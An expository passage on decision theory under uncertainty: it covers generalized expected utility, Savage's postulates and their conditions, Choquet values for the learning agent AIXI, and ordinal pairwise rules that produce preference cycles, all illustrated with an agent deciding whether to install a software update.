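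### Which rules fit the template

Every preference relation has a GEU representation, but representing a whole rule is harder. For every decision problem the rule covers, the designer must supply operations and an order on values that make GEU return the same ranking as the rule. She may not alter the utility function, or the plausibility measure if the rule takes one as input. Chu and Halpern impose this restriction so that an agent using one rule can appear to use another without changing its tastes or beliefs. Maximin and minimax regret take no beliefs as input, so the designer may invent a plausibility measure for them.

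Theorem 3.5 in their paper states that a rule has a GEU representation exactly when it meets two conditions:

- It *respects utility*. If each of two acts has the same utility in every state, the rule ranks them as the utility scale does.
- It is *uniform*. If two acts have the same description, the rule treats them in the same way.

For a rule that uses beliefs, the description of an act lists each utility the act may yield with its plausibility. On belief A, installing has the description (0.7, 10), (0.2, 4), (0.1, 0), where the first number in each pair is the plausibility. For a rule without beliefs, the description lists the act's utility in each state.

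Both conditions are necessary, because GEU calculates the value of an act from its description alone, so it cannot separate two acts with the same description, and because E3 and E4 make it respect utility. To show that the conditions are sufficient, Chu and Halpern let the value of an act be its description. The operation ⊗ forms a pair from a plausibility and a utility, ⊕ takes the union of sets of pairs, and values are ordered as the rule ranks the acts with those descriptions. As in the theorem about preference relations, the proof encodes the ranking entirely in the order on V.

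Maximin, minimax regret, maxmin expected utility and the two possibilistic rules meet both conditions. Choquet expected utility fails the second. In Chu and Halpern's example, there are three states, and the agent is certain the true state is one of the first two but has no evidence about which. The agent's belief in an event is 1 if the event contains both of these states and 0 otherwise. Act a₁ yields utilities of 1, 2 and 3 in the three states, and act a₂ yields 3, 2 and 1. Under either act, each utility comes from a single state, so the agent's belief in getting it is 0. The two acts therefore have identical descriptions, so GEU has to rank them as equal.

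The Choquet value of act a₁ is 1, because the act is sure to yield at least 1 and the agent has no belief that it will yield more. The value of act a₂ is 2, because it yields at least 2 in both of the states that the agent considers possible. This is clearly the better judgement. The description is at fault because it leaves out the agent's belief in the event "at least 2". With probabilities, one could recover the missing number by adding, but belief functions are not decomposable.

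Chu and Halpern find uniformity reasonable for rules without beliefs but less compelling for rules with them. If a rule without beliefs separates two acts that have equal utility in every state, it must depend on something that the utility function should have included. But there may be a good reason for a rule with beliefs to depend on sets of outcomes. The rank-dependent rules for known probabilities do so and still have GEU representations, because the probabilities of single outcomes determine the probabilities of sets.

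One way to bring the Choquet rule back into the template is to replace the belief function with the set of probability measures compatible with it and use maxmin expected utility. In the example, these are all the measures that give the third state a probability of 0, and the lowest expected utilities are again 1 and 2. But this changes how belief is represented, because a belief function gives any two events comparable degrees, whereas the set of measures leaves some events unranked.

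The other way, an *ordinal* representation, lets the designer change the utility function and the plausibility measure as long as consequences and events keep their order. A rule has an ordinal GEU representation exactly when it ranks acts that have only one possible consequence in the order of those consequences (Theorem 3.7). Almost every sensible rule does this, including Choquet expected utility, so Chu and Halpern call GEU a universal decision rule.

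The proof labels each utility with its consequence and each plausibility with its event, so consequence c gets the utility (u(c), c) and event X gets the plausibility (Pl(X), X). The orders ignore the labels, so comparisons between utilities or between plausibilities don't change. The operations do use the labels, however, and the value they produce is enough to reconstruct the entire act. In the example, the events {state 1} and {state 3} both have a belief of 0, but their labels differ, so a₁ and a₂ now get different GEU values. These values are then ranked as the original rule ranks the acts. This requires a small change to the plausibility scale, which has to allow two different elements to rank equally.

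Theorem 3.7 gives a designer little practical help, because the template adds nothing if a program carries every event and consequence along as a label and then calls the original rule. Theorem 3.5 is more useful, since it specifies what information the evaluation routine must receive. A list of utilities with their plausibilities is enough if the rule is uniform; otherwise, she has to pass more. Choquet expected utility requires only a little more. For each utility, the routine needs the belief that the act yields at least that much, instead of exactly that much.

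### Values under ignorance for a universal learning agent

Wyeth and Hutter apply the Choquet integral to the ideal learning agent AIXI. The agent evaluates *histories*, which are sequences of its actions and the observations and rewards that follow. A hypothesis may give probability 0.5 to the beginning of a history but only 0.4 in total to its possible continuations. If the missing 0.1 represents ignorance rather than a chance of death, the agent's beliefs correspond to a set of probability measures that covers every way of distributing the 0.1 among the continuations. For bounded utilities, the Choquet integral equals the lowest expected utility over this set.

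Their Theorem 11 concerns AIXI's standard value function, which adds up the discounted rewards the agent expects and counts nothing once the predictions stop. They prove that the Choquet integral of the total discounted reward gives the same value if there are finitely many possible rewards, none is negative and 0 is among them. The two values agree because a pessimist who doesn't know what follows assumes the worst continuation, in which every later reward is 0 and so, as with death, nothing is added to the total.

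One of the paper's examples shows why the condition about 0 matters. At each step the agent can take a safe action with reward 1 or a risky action with reward 2. Each risky action has a one-half chance of ending the predictions before the reward arrives. Rewards at successive steps are weighted 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Under the standard value function, always choosing the safe action has value 1 and always choosing the risky one has value 2/3. But the only rewards in this world are 1 and 2, so the worst continuation that an ignorant agent considers still gives a reward of 1 at every step. The Choquet value of always choosing the risky action is therefore 4/3, and the agent prefers it to the safe one. If the missing probability really was a chance of death, this pessimistic agent is reckless, because none of its possible rewards is as bad as dying.

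The Choquet integral also lets the designer replace rewards with a utility function over whole histories. Wyeth and Hutter require this function to be continuous, which roughly means that events in the distant future have little effect on its value. Without such a condition, there may be no best policy. For example, suppose an agent gets an undiscounted reward of 1 − 1/t for first pressing a button at step t, and nothing if it never presses it. Waiting one more step always increases the reward, but an agent that waits forever gets nothing.

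Their computability result, Theorem 16, concerns *lower semicomputable* quantities. A program can approximate such a quantity with rising estimates that converge to it, though it may never be able to determine how close they are. If the utility function is continuous, non-negative and lower semicomputable, and the agent's beliefs about histories are lower semicomputable too, then so are the Choquet value of a policy and the value of the best policy. The estimates only rise because the integral is pessimistic. While the program is still computing what a hypothesis predicts, it values the undetermined part at the worst possible continuation, and further predictions cannot lower that value. The standard value function, which treats missing probability as death, is not lower semicomputable in general when rewards can be negative, because a new prediction may reveal losses that death would have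 prevented and so lower the estimate.

The practical gain is limited. Wyeth and Hutter point out that their theorem does not directly improve the known method for approximating AIXI, which requires only a weaker form of computability. The Choquet integral also cannot express every utility function a designer might want under the death interpretation. It always values an interrupted history the same as that history's worst continuation, but a designer may want to rate an early end above a future full of losses. Wyeth and Hutter do not claim that ignorance justifies pessimism. They suggest that one might instead look for a principled way to redistribute the missing probability, which would give the agent a single probability measure again.

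## Enforcing rationality postulates through the operations

A designer who has chosen a decision rule still needs to know how the agent will behave in untested cases. The agent might prefer act A to B, B to C, and C to A, or its choice between two acts might depend on a state in which both have the same result. Savage's postulates rule out both behaviours. Chu and Halpern translate six of the postulates into conditions on the plausibilities, utilities and operations of GEU, so a designer can impose or drop each one separately.

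### The six postulates

The notation a ≾ b means that act b is at least as good as act a, a ≺ b means that b is better, and a ∼ b means that the agent is indifferent. The act ⟨a, X, b⟩ has the consequences of a in the states in X and those of b in all other states. For example, ⟨N, {sound}, W⟩ has utility 10 if the update is sound and 5 otherwise. A consequence c also stands for the act that yields c in every state.

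- P1: The agent ranks every pair of acts, ties allowed (P1a, completeness). If b is at least as good as a, and c is at least as good as b, then c is at least as good as a (P1b, transitivity).
- P2, the sure-thing principle: If two acts agree outside an event, replacing the part they share with a different shared part does not change their ranking.
- P3: The agent ranks consequences the same way on every event that makes a difference to its preferences.
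- P4: Which of two events the agent would rather bet on does not depend on the prizes.
- P5: At least one consequence is better than another.
- P6: If b is better than a, then for any consequence c one can divide the states into finitely many events, each so minor that changing either act to c on any one of them leaves b's side ahead.

P3 fails if the owner prefers a connected machine to a disconnected one when the update is sound, but prefers the reverse when the update lets attackers in. The usual repair is to describe the consequences in more detail, for instance as "connected and safe" and "connected and exposed". P4 is harder to repair, and Lehmann rejects it because people may reasonably bet on a vague estimate only when the stakes are low.

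If every act with finitely many consequences is available, P1 to P5 give the agent an ordering of events that behaves like an ordering by probability. Turning that ordering into a unique set of numbers requires P6. Savage's seventh postulate matters only for acts with infinitely many consequences.

### The matching conditions

The conditions use the value of an act a on an event X, which is the GEU formula applied only to the states in X. On belief A, for instance, installing has the value 0.2 × 4 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.8 on the event that there is some fault. E(X) is the set of values that the agent's acts have on X, S is the set of all states, and Xᶜ is the set of states outside X. The value of a bet that yields utility u on X and v elsewhere is written [u, X, v] and equals Pl(X) ⊗ u ⊕ Pl(Xᶜ) ⊗ v. This value is u if X is certain and v if X is impossible.

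| | Postulate on acts | Condition on values (A1a to A6) |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | a ≾ b or b ≾ a | x ≾ y or y ≾ x, for x, y in E(S) |
| 1b | If a ≾ b and b ≾ c, then a ≾ c | If x ≾ y and y ≾ z, then x ≾ z, for x, y, z in E(S) |
| 2 | ⟨a, X, b⟩ ≾ ⟨a′, X, b⟩ exactly when ⟨a, X, b′⟩ ≾ ⟨a′, X, b′⟩ | x ⊕ y ≾ x′ ⊕ y exactly when x ⊕ y′ ≾ x′ ⊕ y′, for x, x′ in E(X) and y, y′ in E(Xᶜ) |
| 3 | If some a, a′ have ⟨a, X, b⟩ ≺ ⟨a′, X, b⟩ for every b, then c ≾ c′ exactly when ⟨c, X, b⟩ ≾ ⟨c′, X, b⟩ for every b | If some x, x′ in E(X) have x ⊕ y ≺ x′ ⊕ y for every y in E(Xᶜ), then u ≾ u′ exactly when Pl(X) ⊗ u ⊕ y ≾ Pl(X) ⊗ u′ ⊕ y for every such y |
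| 4 | If d ≺ c and d′ ≺ c′, then ⟨c, X, d⟩ ≾ ⟨c, Y, d⟩ exactly when ⟨c′, X, d′⟩ ≾ ⟨c′, Y, d′⟩ | If v ≺ u and v′ ≺ u′, then [u, X, v] ≾ [u, Y, v] exactly when [u′, X, v′] ≾ [u′, Y, v′] |
| 5 | c ≺ c′ for some c, c′ | u ≺ u′ for some utilities u, u′ of consequences |
| 6 | If a ≺ b, then for each c some partition Z₁, …, Zₙ of S has ⟨c, Zᵢ, a⟩ ≺ b and a ≺ ⟨c, Zᵢ, b⟩ for every i | If a has value x, b has value y and x ≺ y, then for each u some partition Z₁, …, Zₙ of S keeps that order when Pl(Zᵢ) ⊗ u replaces the value of either act on any one Zᵢ |

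Chu and Halpern's Theorem 4.1 applies to any combination of the seven rows. Within certain classes of decision problems, the preference relation that GEU produces satisfies the postulates in the chosen rows exactly when the decision problem satisfies the conditions beside them. Savage's theorem gives no such result for only some of his postulates, because his derivation of utilities and probabilities uses all of them together.

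The classes differ from row to row. Completeness and transitivity need no restriction. P2, P3 and P6 compare parts of acts, so they need an additive decision problem, in which

$$\mathrm{GEU}(\langle a,X,b\rangle)=\mathrm{GEU}_X(a)\oplus \mathrm{GEU}_{X^c}(b)$$

for every event X other than the impossible and the certain one. Here GEU with a subscript is the value of the act on that event. Given this equation, the proof for P2 is short. Each side of the postulate compares two acts that share a part, and the equation turns each comparison into the corresponding comparison in A2.

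Without additivity, harmless-looking operations can produce odd preferences. Suppose a possibility measure gives 1 to a sound update, 0.5 to a minor fault and 0.2 to a serious one, and the operations are ordinary multiplication and addition. An act with utilities (5, 0, 0) in the three states has the value 5, and one with (4, 0, 0) has the value 4. If the utility of both acts under a minor fault rises from 0 to 5, the first act becomes (5, 5, 0). Its value is still 5, because the formula groups the two states with equal utility and their joint possibility is 1. But the second act becomes (4, 5, 0), and its value rises to 4 + 2.5 = 6.5. The agent now prefers the second act, although it is worse when the update is sound and no better in any other state. A designer who checked only ⊕ would miss the problem, because ⊕ is still ordinary addition.

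The other restriction is on the set of acts, and it applies to every row except 1a and 1b. Either every function from states to consequences with finitely many values must be available, or the menu must be *whole*, which means that for each value it contains either every act with that value or none of them. The three acts in the update example do not form a whole menu on belief A, because waiting has an expected utility of 5 and so does an act with utilities 6, 4 and 0, which the agent can't perform.

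The simplest course is to test the rule on all 343 acts that the states and consequences allow. The three real acts can't test P2, because no two of them have the same consequence in any state. They therefore have no shared part to replace, and every ranking of them satisfies P2 trivially. If the rule ranks acts independently of the menu and satisfies P1, P2 and P4 on all 343 acts, it also satisfies them on any smaller menu.

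The designer drops A1a to allow unranked acts while keeping the rest of Savage's postulates. In the 2003 text, Chu and Halpern say to drop A1b, which would remove transitivity instead. Their November 2004 revision corrects this and also moves P5 from the class of all problems to the class with the restriction on acts. Lehmann quotes Savage's guess that the idea of using partial orders "would prove a blind alley", and describes his own postulates as a first step into it.

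### How the familiar rules fare

*Maximin* fails A2. In its GEU form, ⊕ takes the smaller of two values, and

$$\min(1,3)=1<2=\min(2,3),\qquad \min(1,0)=0=\min(2,0).$$

The agent strictly prefers 2 to 1 when the shared value is 3, but is indifferent when it is 0. The update agent lost its preference for waiting in the same way, because the result was 0 in the state where the disk fails whatever the agent does. If the machine's owner received something worth 10 in that state, whatever the agent did, the agent would go back to waiting.

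Minimax regret does no better than maximin on this test, because the two rules rank acts identically when all 343 acts are on the menu. The best achievable utility is then 10 in every state, so an act's largest regret is 10 minus its lowest utility.

*Maxmin expected utility* violates A2 more seriously, because a part shared by two options can reverse a strict preference between them. This happens with Ellsberg's urn, in which only the proportion of red balls is known. Suppose the agent holds two probability measures over red, black and yellow, (1/3, 2/3, 0) and (1/3, 0, 2/3). Winning a prize has utility 1 and winning nothing has utility 0.

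| Bet | Value on each measure | Lower number |
|---|---|---|
| Red | (1/3, 1/3) | 1/3 |
| Black | (2/3, 0) | 0 |
| Red or yellow | (1/3, 1) | 1/3 |
| Black or yellow | (2/3, 2/3) | 2/3 |

Red beats black, yet black-or-yellow beats red-or-yellow. The second pair of bets only adds a prize on yellow to the first pair, which adds (0, 2/3) to the value of each bet. This raises the lower number for black, because the prize pays only under the measure that gives black its lower number, but it leaves the lower number for red unchanged.

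The problem is the order on values, since ⊕ here is ordinary addition. Suppose the designer keeps everything else but ranks pairs component by component, so that one pair is at least as high as another only when both its numbers are. A2 then holds, because adding the same pair to both sides never changes such a comparison. But the order is no longer complete, so the agent can no longer rank red against black, or black-or-yellow against red-or-yellow.

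Suppose an agent ranks options by pairs of expected utilities, one under belief A and one under belief B. If the ranking is complete and transitive, places one pair above another whenever both its numbers are higher, and doesn't change when the same pair is added to both, then it must follow a weighted sum of the two numbers with nonnegative weights, except perhaps in breaking ties between equal sums. A weighted sum of expected utilities is equivalent to expected utility under a weighted average of the measures. An agent that keeps A and B separate must therefore give up completeness, transitivity or the sure-thing principle, or else behave as though it had averaged the two beliefs.

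Suppose the agent scores each act on three criteria and prefers the act that does better on most of them. Many designers would find this rule natural, but it violates transitivity. On security, installing beats testing and testing beats waiting. On lost working time, waiting is best, installing requires one restart, and testing takes longest. On the safety of files, testing the update is best, waiting is next, and installing immediately is worst. Installing therefore beats testing by two criteria to one, testing beats waiting by two to one, and waiting beats installing by two to one. If the scores are expected scores under one probability measure, and the states can be divided finely enough for P6, this majority rule satisfies every other postulate on the list.

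*Lexicographic utility* violates P6. An agent that ranks acts by file safety first and convenience second prefers act b to act a if neither puts the files at risk and b is more convenient. Let the consequence c be the loss of all files. However finely the states are divided, at least one of the resulting events has a positive probability. Changing b to c on that event puts the files at some risk, which makes b worse than a.

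P6 also fails for every agent that has finitely many states and satisfies the other five postulates, including the standard agent in the update example. Let d be a better consequence than c. Replacing c with d one state at a time turns c for certain into d for certain, so the replacement must make a difference in at least one state, s. The act that yields d in s and c elsewhere is therefore better than c for certain. P6 requires a partition of the states into events such that getting d on any one event, and c elsewhere, is worse than getting d in s alone. But one of those events contains s, and getting d on that whole event can't be worse than getting it in s alone.

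Savage's agent has infinitely many states. A designer can approximate this by including the results of coin flips in the description of each state. On belief A, installing beats testing by 7.8 to 6.4, and three flips divide the states finely enough to satisfy P6 for that pair. Two flips are too few because each piece of the sound state has a probability of 0.175, and giving installation the worst consequence on one piece would reduce its value to 6.05, below testing's 6.4. Closer pairs need more flips, and no finite number is enough for every pair. A program that already has its probabilities doesn't need P6 to derive them, so failing P6 for this reason alone is harmless.

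The table shows which postulates each rule satisfies when all acts are available. The P6 entries assume infinitely many states and, for rules that use probability measures, finitely many measures that one can divide as finely as one likes.

| Rule | P1a | P1b | P2 | P3 | P4 | P5 | P6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Maximin | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | no |
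| Maxmin expected utility | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Several measures, component by component | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Majority of three expected scores | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Lexicographic expected utility | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |

The component-by-component order fails P6 because two acts can tie on one measure while one of them is better on the other measure. Making the better act even slightly worse on the measure where they tie then leaves the two acts unranked.

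The table omits Choquet expected utility because the ordinary GEU formula cannot compute its values from the original plausibilities and utilities, so A1 to A6 do not apply to it. *Generalized Expected Utility as a Universal Decision Rule* (Fargier and Pomeret-Coquot, 2024) extends the formula to cover measures that are not decomposable, and with them the Choquet rule. It uses a generalized mass function, the counterpart of the weights that a belief function puts on sets of states. Until someone restates the conditions for the extended formula, a designer who uses the Choquet rule has to test the postulates directly on the acts.

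### Simpler checks

A1 to A6 refer to the values that acts actually attain, which makes them exact but tedious to check. Three of them follow from stronger conditions on the whole domain, which are easier to verify.

Chu and Halpern point out that a complete and transitive order on V is sufficient for A1 but not necessary. If the agent has only two acts, and one is better under both beliefs, its preferences are complete even though the component-by-component order on pairs is not.

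For A2, it is enough that the decision problem is additive and that ⊕ satisfies *cancellation*:

$$x\precsim y\quad\text{exactly when}\quad x\oplus z\precsim y\oplus z,\qquad\text{for all }x,y,z\text{ in }V.$$

Both comparisons in A2 then reduce to x ≾ x′. Monotonicity is the left-to-right half of this condition. If every value has an inverse, the other half follows by adding the inverse of z to both sides.

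Monotonicity prevents preferences from being reversed, and the other half prevents them from being lost. Taking the minimum is monotonic, so under maximin a shared part can turn a preference into a tie but never reverse it. The order by the lower number is not monotonic under addition, so it permits the reversal in Ellsberg's urn. Monotonicity may be enough for a designer who can tolerate lost preferences but not reversed ones.

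Once cancellation holds, A3 becomes simpler too, because the shared value y drops out. The designer only needs to check that ⊗ preserves the order of utilities, meaning that for each event X that makes a difference, u ≾ u′ exactly when Pl(X) ⊗ u ≾ Pl(X) ⊗ u′. Multiplication by a positive probability meets this condition. A table of words fails it if "unlikely" combined with "bad" and "unlikely" combined with "terrible" both give "slight worry", provided that an unlikely event is supposed to make a difference.

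No such shortcut works in general for A4, but a program can test it exhaustively when there are few states. The update example has 8 events and 7 consequences of different utility, so there are 28 pairs of events and 21 pairs of prizes. The agent should rank each pair of events the same way for all 21 pairs of prizes, so the test takes 588 comparisons of bets. A5 requires only one pair of consequences with different grades.

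The number of checks needed to test A2 exhaustively grows much faster. Of the 58,653 pairs of acts in the example, 21,609 agree in at least one state, and P2 constrains all of these. If the states were defined by thirty yes-or-no facts instead of there being only three, no program could check every pair, but a proof of cancellation would still take only a few lines.

### Whether A2 says anything new

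A sceptic could object that the translation achieves very little, since replacing each act in P2 by its value and writing ⊕ where the acts join gives A2. The proof in Chu and Halpern does almost exactly this. Savage's theorem derives a probability measure and a utility function from postulates about preferences that look quite different, whereas the conditions in Theorem 4.1 have the same form as the postulates it starts from.

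This is correct as a point about explanation. A2 does not explain why a rational agent should obey the sure-thing principle to someone who doubts it, and testing A2 exhaustively is hardly less work than testing P2. But A2 helps the designer find what to change. P2 concerns a finished ranking of acts, so a violation of P2 does not indicate which part of the program to fix. A2 concerns only ⊕ and the order on values, and the separate requirement of additivity covers ⊗, the plausibilities and the utilities. In the urn example, this separation was enough to trace the violation to the order and leave the rest of the program alone. Translating P2 into A2 also makes the cancellation test possible, because P2 does not refer to an operation that could have inverses.

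### A standard agent in disguise

Unusual operations do not guarantee unusual behaviour. Suppose all utilities and values are positive real numbers and plausibilities are ordinary probabilities. Let ⊕ be multiplication, and let p ⊗ u be u to the power p. Then

$$\mathrm{GEU}(a)=\prod_{s}u(a(s))^{\Pr(s)},\qquad \log \mathrm{GEU}(a)=\sum_{s}\Pr(s)\,\log u(a(s)).$$

Taking logarithms does not change the order of positive numbers, so this agent ranks acts by the expected value of log u. Although its code contains no addition or averaging, it is a standard agent whose actual utility function is the logarithm of the one the designer entered. It therefore passes the checks for additivity and cancellation for the same reason that any standard agent does.

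A designer who misses this may adjust the utilities in a way that changes the agent's choice. The worst consequence in the update example has utility 0, which this domain doesn't allow. Adding a small constant to every utility would remove the zero, and under expected utility it wouldn't affect the choice, but here the choice depends on the constant. On belief A, adding 1 gives installing a value of about 7.39 and testing about 7.27, so the agent installs. Adding 0.5 gives installing about 6.54 and testing about 6.75, so the agent tests. The changes that don't affect the choice in this domain are multiplying every utility by the same positive number and raising every utility to the same positive power, because they leave the logarithms of the utilities on an equivalent scale.

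On a numerical scale, it is hard to avoid reproducing expected utility in another form. By a theorem about associative operations, any continuous associative operation on an interval of real numbers that allows cancellation is ordinary addition after a suitable relabelling of the numbers. By Savage's theorem, an agent that satisfies all six postulates on all acts with finitely many consequences ranks those acts by expected utility for some probability measure and some utility function, whatever operations it uses internally. A designer who enforces all six postulates may get a more convenient program from GEU, but the agent will still choose as an expected utility maximiser would. GEU changes behaviour only where the designer drops a postulate, so it matters which postulates are worth keeping.

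### Transitivity

The traditional argument for transitivity is the *money pump*. Suppose an agent follows the majority rule above and will pay a cent to exchange any act for one it prefers. It starts with waiting and pays a cent to switch to testing, another to switch to installing, and a third to return to waiting. It has lost three cents, and nothing in its preferences prevents it from repeating the cycle.

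The agent could escape by noticing the pattern and refusing to trade, so the money pump alone is not conclusive. Cyclic preferences cause a more basic problem even without a trader. When all three acts are available, the agent prefers some other act to each of them, so a program that looks for the best act has nothing to return. If the program instead compares acts one after another and keeps the winner, the result depends on the order in which the code lists them. Transitivity also reduces the number of comparisons needed. With complete and transitive preferences, the agent can find a best act among a thousand with 999 comparisons, but if cycles are possible, it may need all 499,500.

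The case against strict enforcement is stronger for indifference than for preference. An agent with noisy estimates might reasonably ignore differences in expected utility of 0.5 or less. Under the average of beliefs A and B, the expected utilities are 5.55 for testing, 5.5 for installing and 5 for waiting. The agent is then indifferent between testing and installing, and between installing and waiting, but prefers testing to waiting. This violates P1b, but testing is still a best choice because the agent prefers nothing to it. The violation leads to a loss only if the agent swaps freely between acts it considers equal. It could then swap testing for installing and installing for waiting at no charge, and pay to return to testing. An agent that refuses to swap without a positive reason avoids this loss.

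An owner may also have cyclic preferences, which GEU can represent, and this is a reason to let the agent *record* a cycle. But a cycle can't guide the agent's choice, because no option in it reflects her preferences better than the others. For nearly every agent, it seems right to enforce transitivity in the part of the program that chooses and to ask the owner about any cycle in the recorded preferences. The money pump also has a version aimed at incomplete preferences, and refusing to swap is again the main defence.

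### The sure-thing principle

The sure-thing principle (P2) is more controversial. It is intuitively appealing because a state in which two acts have the same result gives no reason to choose one over the other. It also makes some comparisons easier. If two acts differ only when the update has a serious fault, an agent that satisfies P2 can compare them without working out what happens in the other states. A maxmin agent cannot, because the results in those states may determine which act it prefers.

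Lehmann shows that the principle does not depend on completeness, by deriving it from weaker assumptions about preferences *given* an event. He takes two events A and B with no state in common and assumes transitivity throughout. His other assumptions are these:

- Given an event, the agent is indifferent between acts that agree on it.
- If g is at least as good as f given A, and the agent is indifferent between them given B, then g is at least as good as f given A or B.
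- If g is at least as good as f given A or B, and the agent is indifferent between them given B, then g is at least as good as f given A, unless A is negligible compared with B.

Suppose f and g agree on B, and g is at least as good as f given A or B. The agent is indifferent between them given B, so g must be at least as good given A, unless A is negligible compared with B. If we replace the part they share on B with another shared part, the acts are unchanged on A and still agree on B, so the second assumption makes the new g at least as good as the new f given A or B. If A is negligible compared with B, the agent's preferences given A or B are the same as those given B, so it is indifferent between the new acts. The sure-thing principle therefore holds in both cases.

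People who make Ellsberg's choices have to reject one of these steps. Let A be the event that the ball is red or black, and B the event that it is yellow. Suppose someone prefers a bet on red to a bet on black, and is indifferent between them given yellow. The third assumption then requires her to find red at least as good as black given that the ball is not yellow, and the second requires her to find red-or-yellow at least as good as black-or-yellow. She does not, because adding a prize on yellow introduces uncertainty about the odds of the bet on red but removes it from the bet on black, since black and yellow together have a known probability of two thirds.

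The disagreement is therefore about whether results in different states can complement each other. A defender of P2 can argue that only one state will occur, so a prize she would have won on yellow is no use to her if the ball is black. A critic replies that she chooses before the draw, when she has all the states to consider, and that she can legitimately care about knowing the odds. The Allais choices between large sums of money have the same structure, although their probabilities are known. If the prizes are spread over 100 lottery tickets, both options in each of his two problems give the same prize on 89 of them. That shared prize is a large sum in one problem and nothing in the other, and many people's preferences change with it. *Expected Balanced Uncertain Utility*, a paper in economic theory, notes that P2 has been challenged as a norm as well as a description, and builds a model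 that allows for both kinds of choice.

Defenders also argue from sequences of decisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 1988 proof by Peter Hammond that agents who do not maximize expected utility will, over time, either be inconsistent or stop judging acts by their consequences alone. Some supporters of rival rules deny that their rule has this defect, and others consider it tolerable. The argument has little force for an agent that chooses once. The defect is a real problem for an agent that plans several steps ahead, because a two-stage version of the urn can lead it to abandon its own plan.

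A designer should therefore drop P2 only for a reason that the owner would endorse, such as wanting a guaranteed minimum across conflicting sources of evidence. Wanting to avoid a definite ranking when the sources conflict doesn't justify dropping P2, because the component-by-component order avoids one while keeping P2.

Even with P2, an agent can ignore what happens in events to which it gives no weight. If it assigns a serious fault probability zero, a standard agent is indifferent between "restore the backup if there is a serious fault" and "wipe the disk if there is a serious fault", provided the two acts agree elsewhere. Lehmann objects to Savage's treatment on this ground. In his own system, an event can be negligible compared with another and still matter once the agent learns that it has occurred. *Foundations for Structural Preferences* develops a related idea for choices made in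 stages. It shows that one rule is the smallest departure from expected utility that still identifies an agent's beliefs after events it was virtually certain would not happen. In its example, a firm comparing two unlikely "moonshot" projects may or may not be able to rank them in advance. A simple precaution for the update agent is to break ties between acts by comparing them on the states it has ruled out, so that it is never indifferent between restoring the backup and wiping the disk.

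## What is lost when every scale is only an ordering

Some owners can say only that one event is more plausible than another, or that one consequence is better than another. They can't say by how much, and they can't rank "fairly likely" against "fairly good". These two orderings are easy to obtain and involve no invented numbers, but an agent built on them alone can use essentially only one decision rule, and that rule works well only in special cases.

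### The pairwise likelihood rule

The natural way to use two separate orderings is to compare acts two at a time. The agent prefers act a to act b if the states in which a gives the better consequence are together more plausible than those in which b does:

$$a\succ b\quad\text{exactly when}\quad \{s: a(s)\succ b(s)\}\ \text{is more plausible than}\ \{s: b(s)\succ a(s)\}.$$

Fargier and Perny use this lifting rule to avoid a shared scale. Dubois, Fargier and Prade (2013) proposed it in *Decision-Making under Ordinal Preferences and Comparative Uncertainty* and describe it as the first that comes to mind when the two scales have no common measure. On belief A, the update is sound with probability 0.7, so installing beats both testing and waiting. Testing beats waiting because it does better in two states with a combined probability of 0.9.

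The rule satisfies the sure-thing principle, because a state in which two acts agree belongs to neither set. But it ignores how much better one consequence is than another. Bouyssou and Pirlot (2005) make this precise in *On some ordinal models for decision making under uncertainty*, with a model that includes both this rule and expected utility. In their model, the agent finds a preference difference between the two acts in each state and then combines the differences. For installing against waiting, expected utility averages differences of +5, −1 and −5 to get +2.8 on belief A, while the pairwise rule uses only their signs.

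### Cycles

Suppose the update has failed and the agent can try one of three repairs. The fault is in the driver, the disk or the network, all equally plausible. The owner has graded the results from 1 (worst) to 3 (best).

| Repair | Driver | Disk | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| b | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| c | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Repair b beats repair a if the failure is in the disk or the network, c beats b if it is in the driver or the network, and a beats c if it is in the driver or the disk. Each repair therefore loses to another in two of the three states, so the agent has no best choice. This is Condorcet's paradox of majority voting, with states in place of voters.

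A designer who tests the rule only on the acts at hand may never see a cycle. Installing, testing and waiting cannot form one under any probabilities, because both comparisons involving installing depend on whether a sound update has a probability above one half. But if the agent averages beliefs A and B, the three states have probabilities of 0.45, 0.25 and 0.30, so any two together are more probable than the third. The other acts in the example, with utilities (10, 5, 0), (0, 10, 5) and (5, 0, 10), then form a cycle.

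Belief A produces no cycles on its own. Its probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, so each state is more probable than all the less probable states together. An agent with this belief ranks acts by what they yield if the update is sound, and considers the other states only to break ties.

### What transitivity requires of belief

A different ordinal rule would not avoid the problem. Fargier and Perny define a purely ordinal agent as one whose preference between two acts depends only on which act does better in each state. They assume that the agent ranks all sure consequences, and does so the same way on every event that matters. Under these assumptions, every purely ordinal agent follows the pairwise rule, and the designer can choose only the plausibility ordering.

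Dubois and colleagues show how transitivity restricts that ordering. Suppose the agent considers a sound update more plausible than a minor fault, and also more plausible than a serious fault. Consider three acts whose consequences are good, fair or poor:

| Act | Sound | Minor fault | Serious fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| f | good | fair | fair |
| g | fair | good | fair |
| h | poor | good | good |

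Act f does better than g if the update is sound and worse if it has a minor fault, so the agent prefers f to g. Act g does better than h if the update is sound and worse if it has a serious fault, so the agent prefers g to h. If strict preference is transitive, the agent must prefer f to h. But f does better than h only if the update is sound, and does worse if it has either fault. A sound update must therefore be more plausible than the two kinds of fault combined.

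Probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 violate this requirement, and an agent that has them will prefer h to f, which completes a cycle. The same argument applies with a third kind of fault, a fourth and so on, so a state that is slightly more plausible than each of a thousand others must outweigh all thousand together. Possibility measures behave this way because they do not add up small risks, and here an agent that does add them up cannot have consistent preferences.

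Researchers on default reasoning, which draws ordinary conclusions and withdraws them when exceptions appear, had already studied orderings with this property. The agent accepts conclusions that are more plausible than their opposites, along with everything that follows from them together. If it accepts that there is no minor fault and that there is no serious fault, it also accepts that there is no fault. In a fair lottery with a thousand tickets, each ticket will very probably lose, but the agent can't accept this about each one, because it would then have to accept that no ticket wins. It therefore has to treat each ticket's winning as at least as plausible as its losing.

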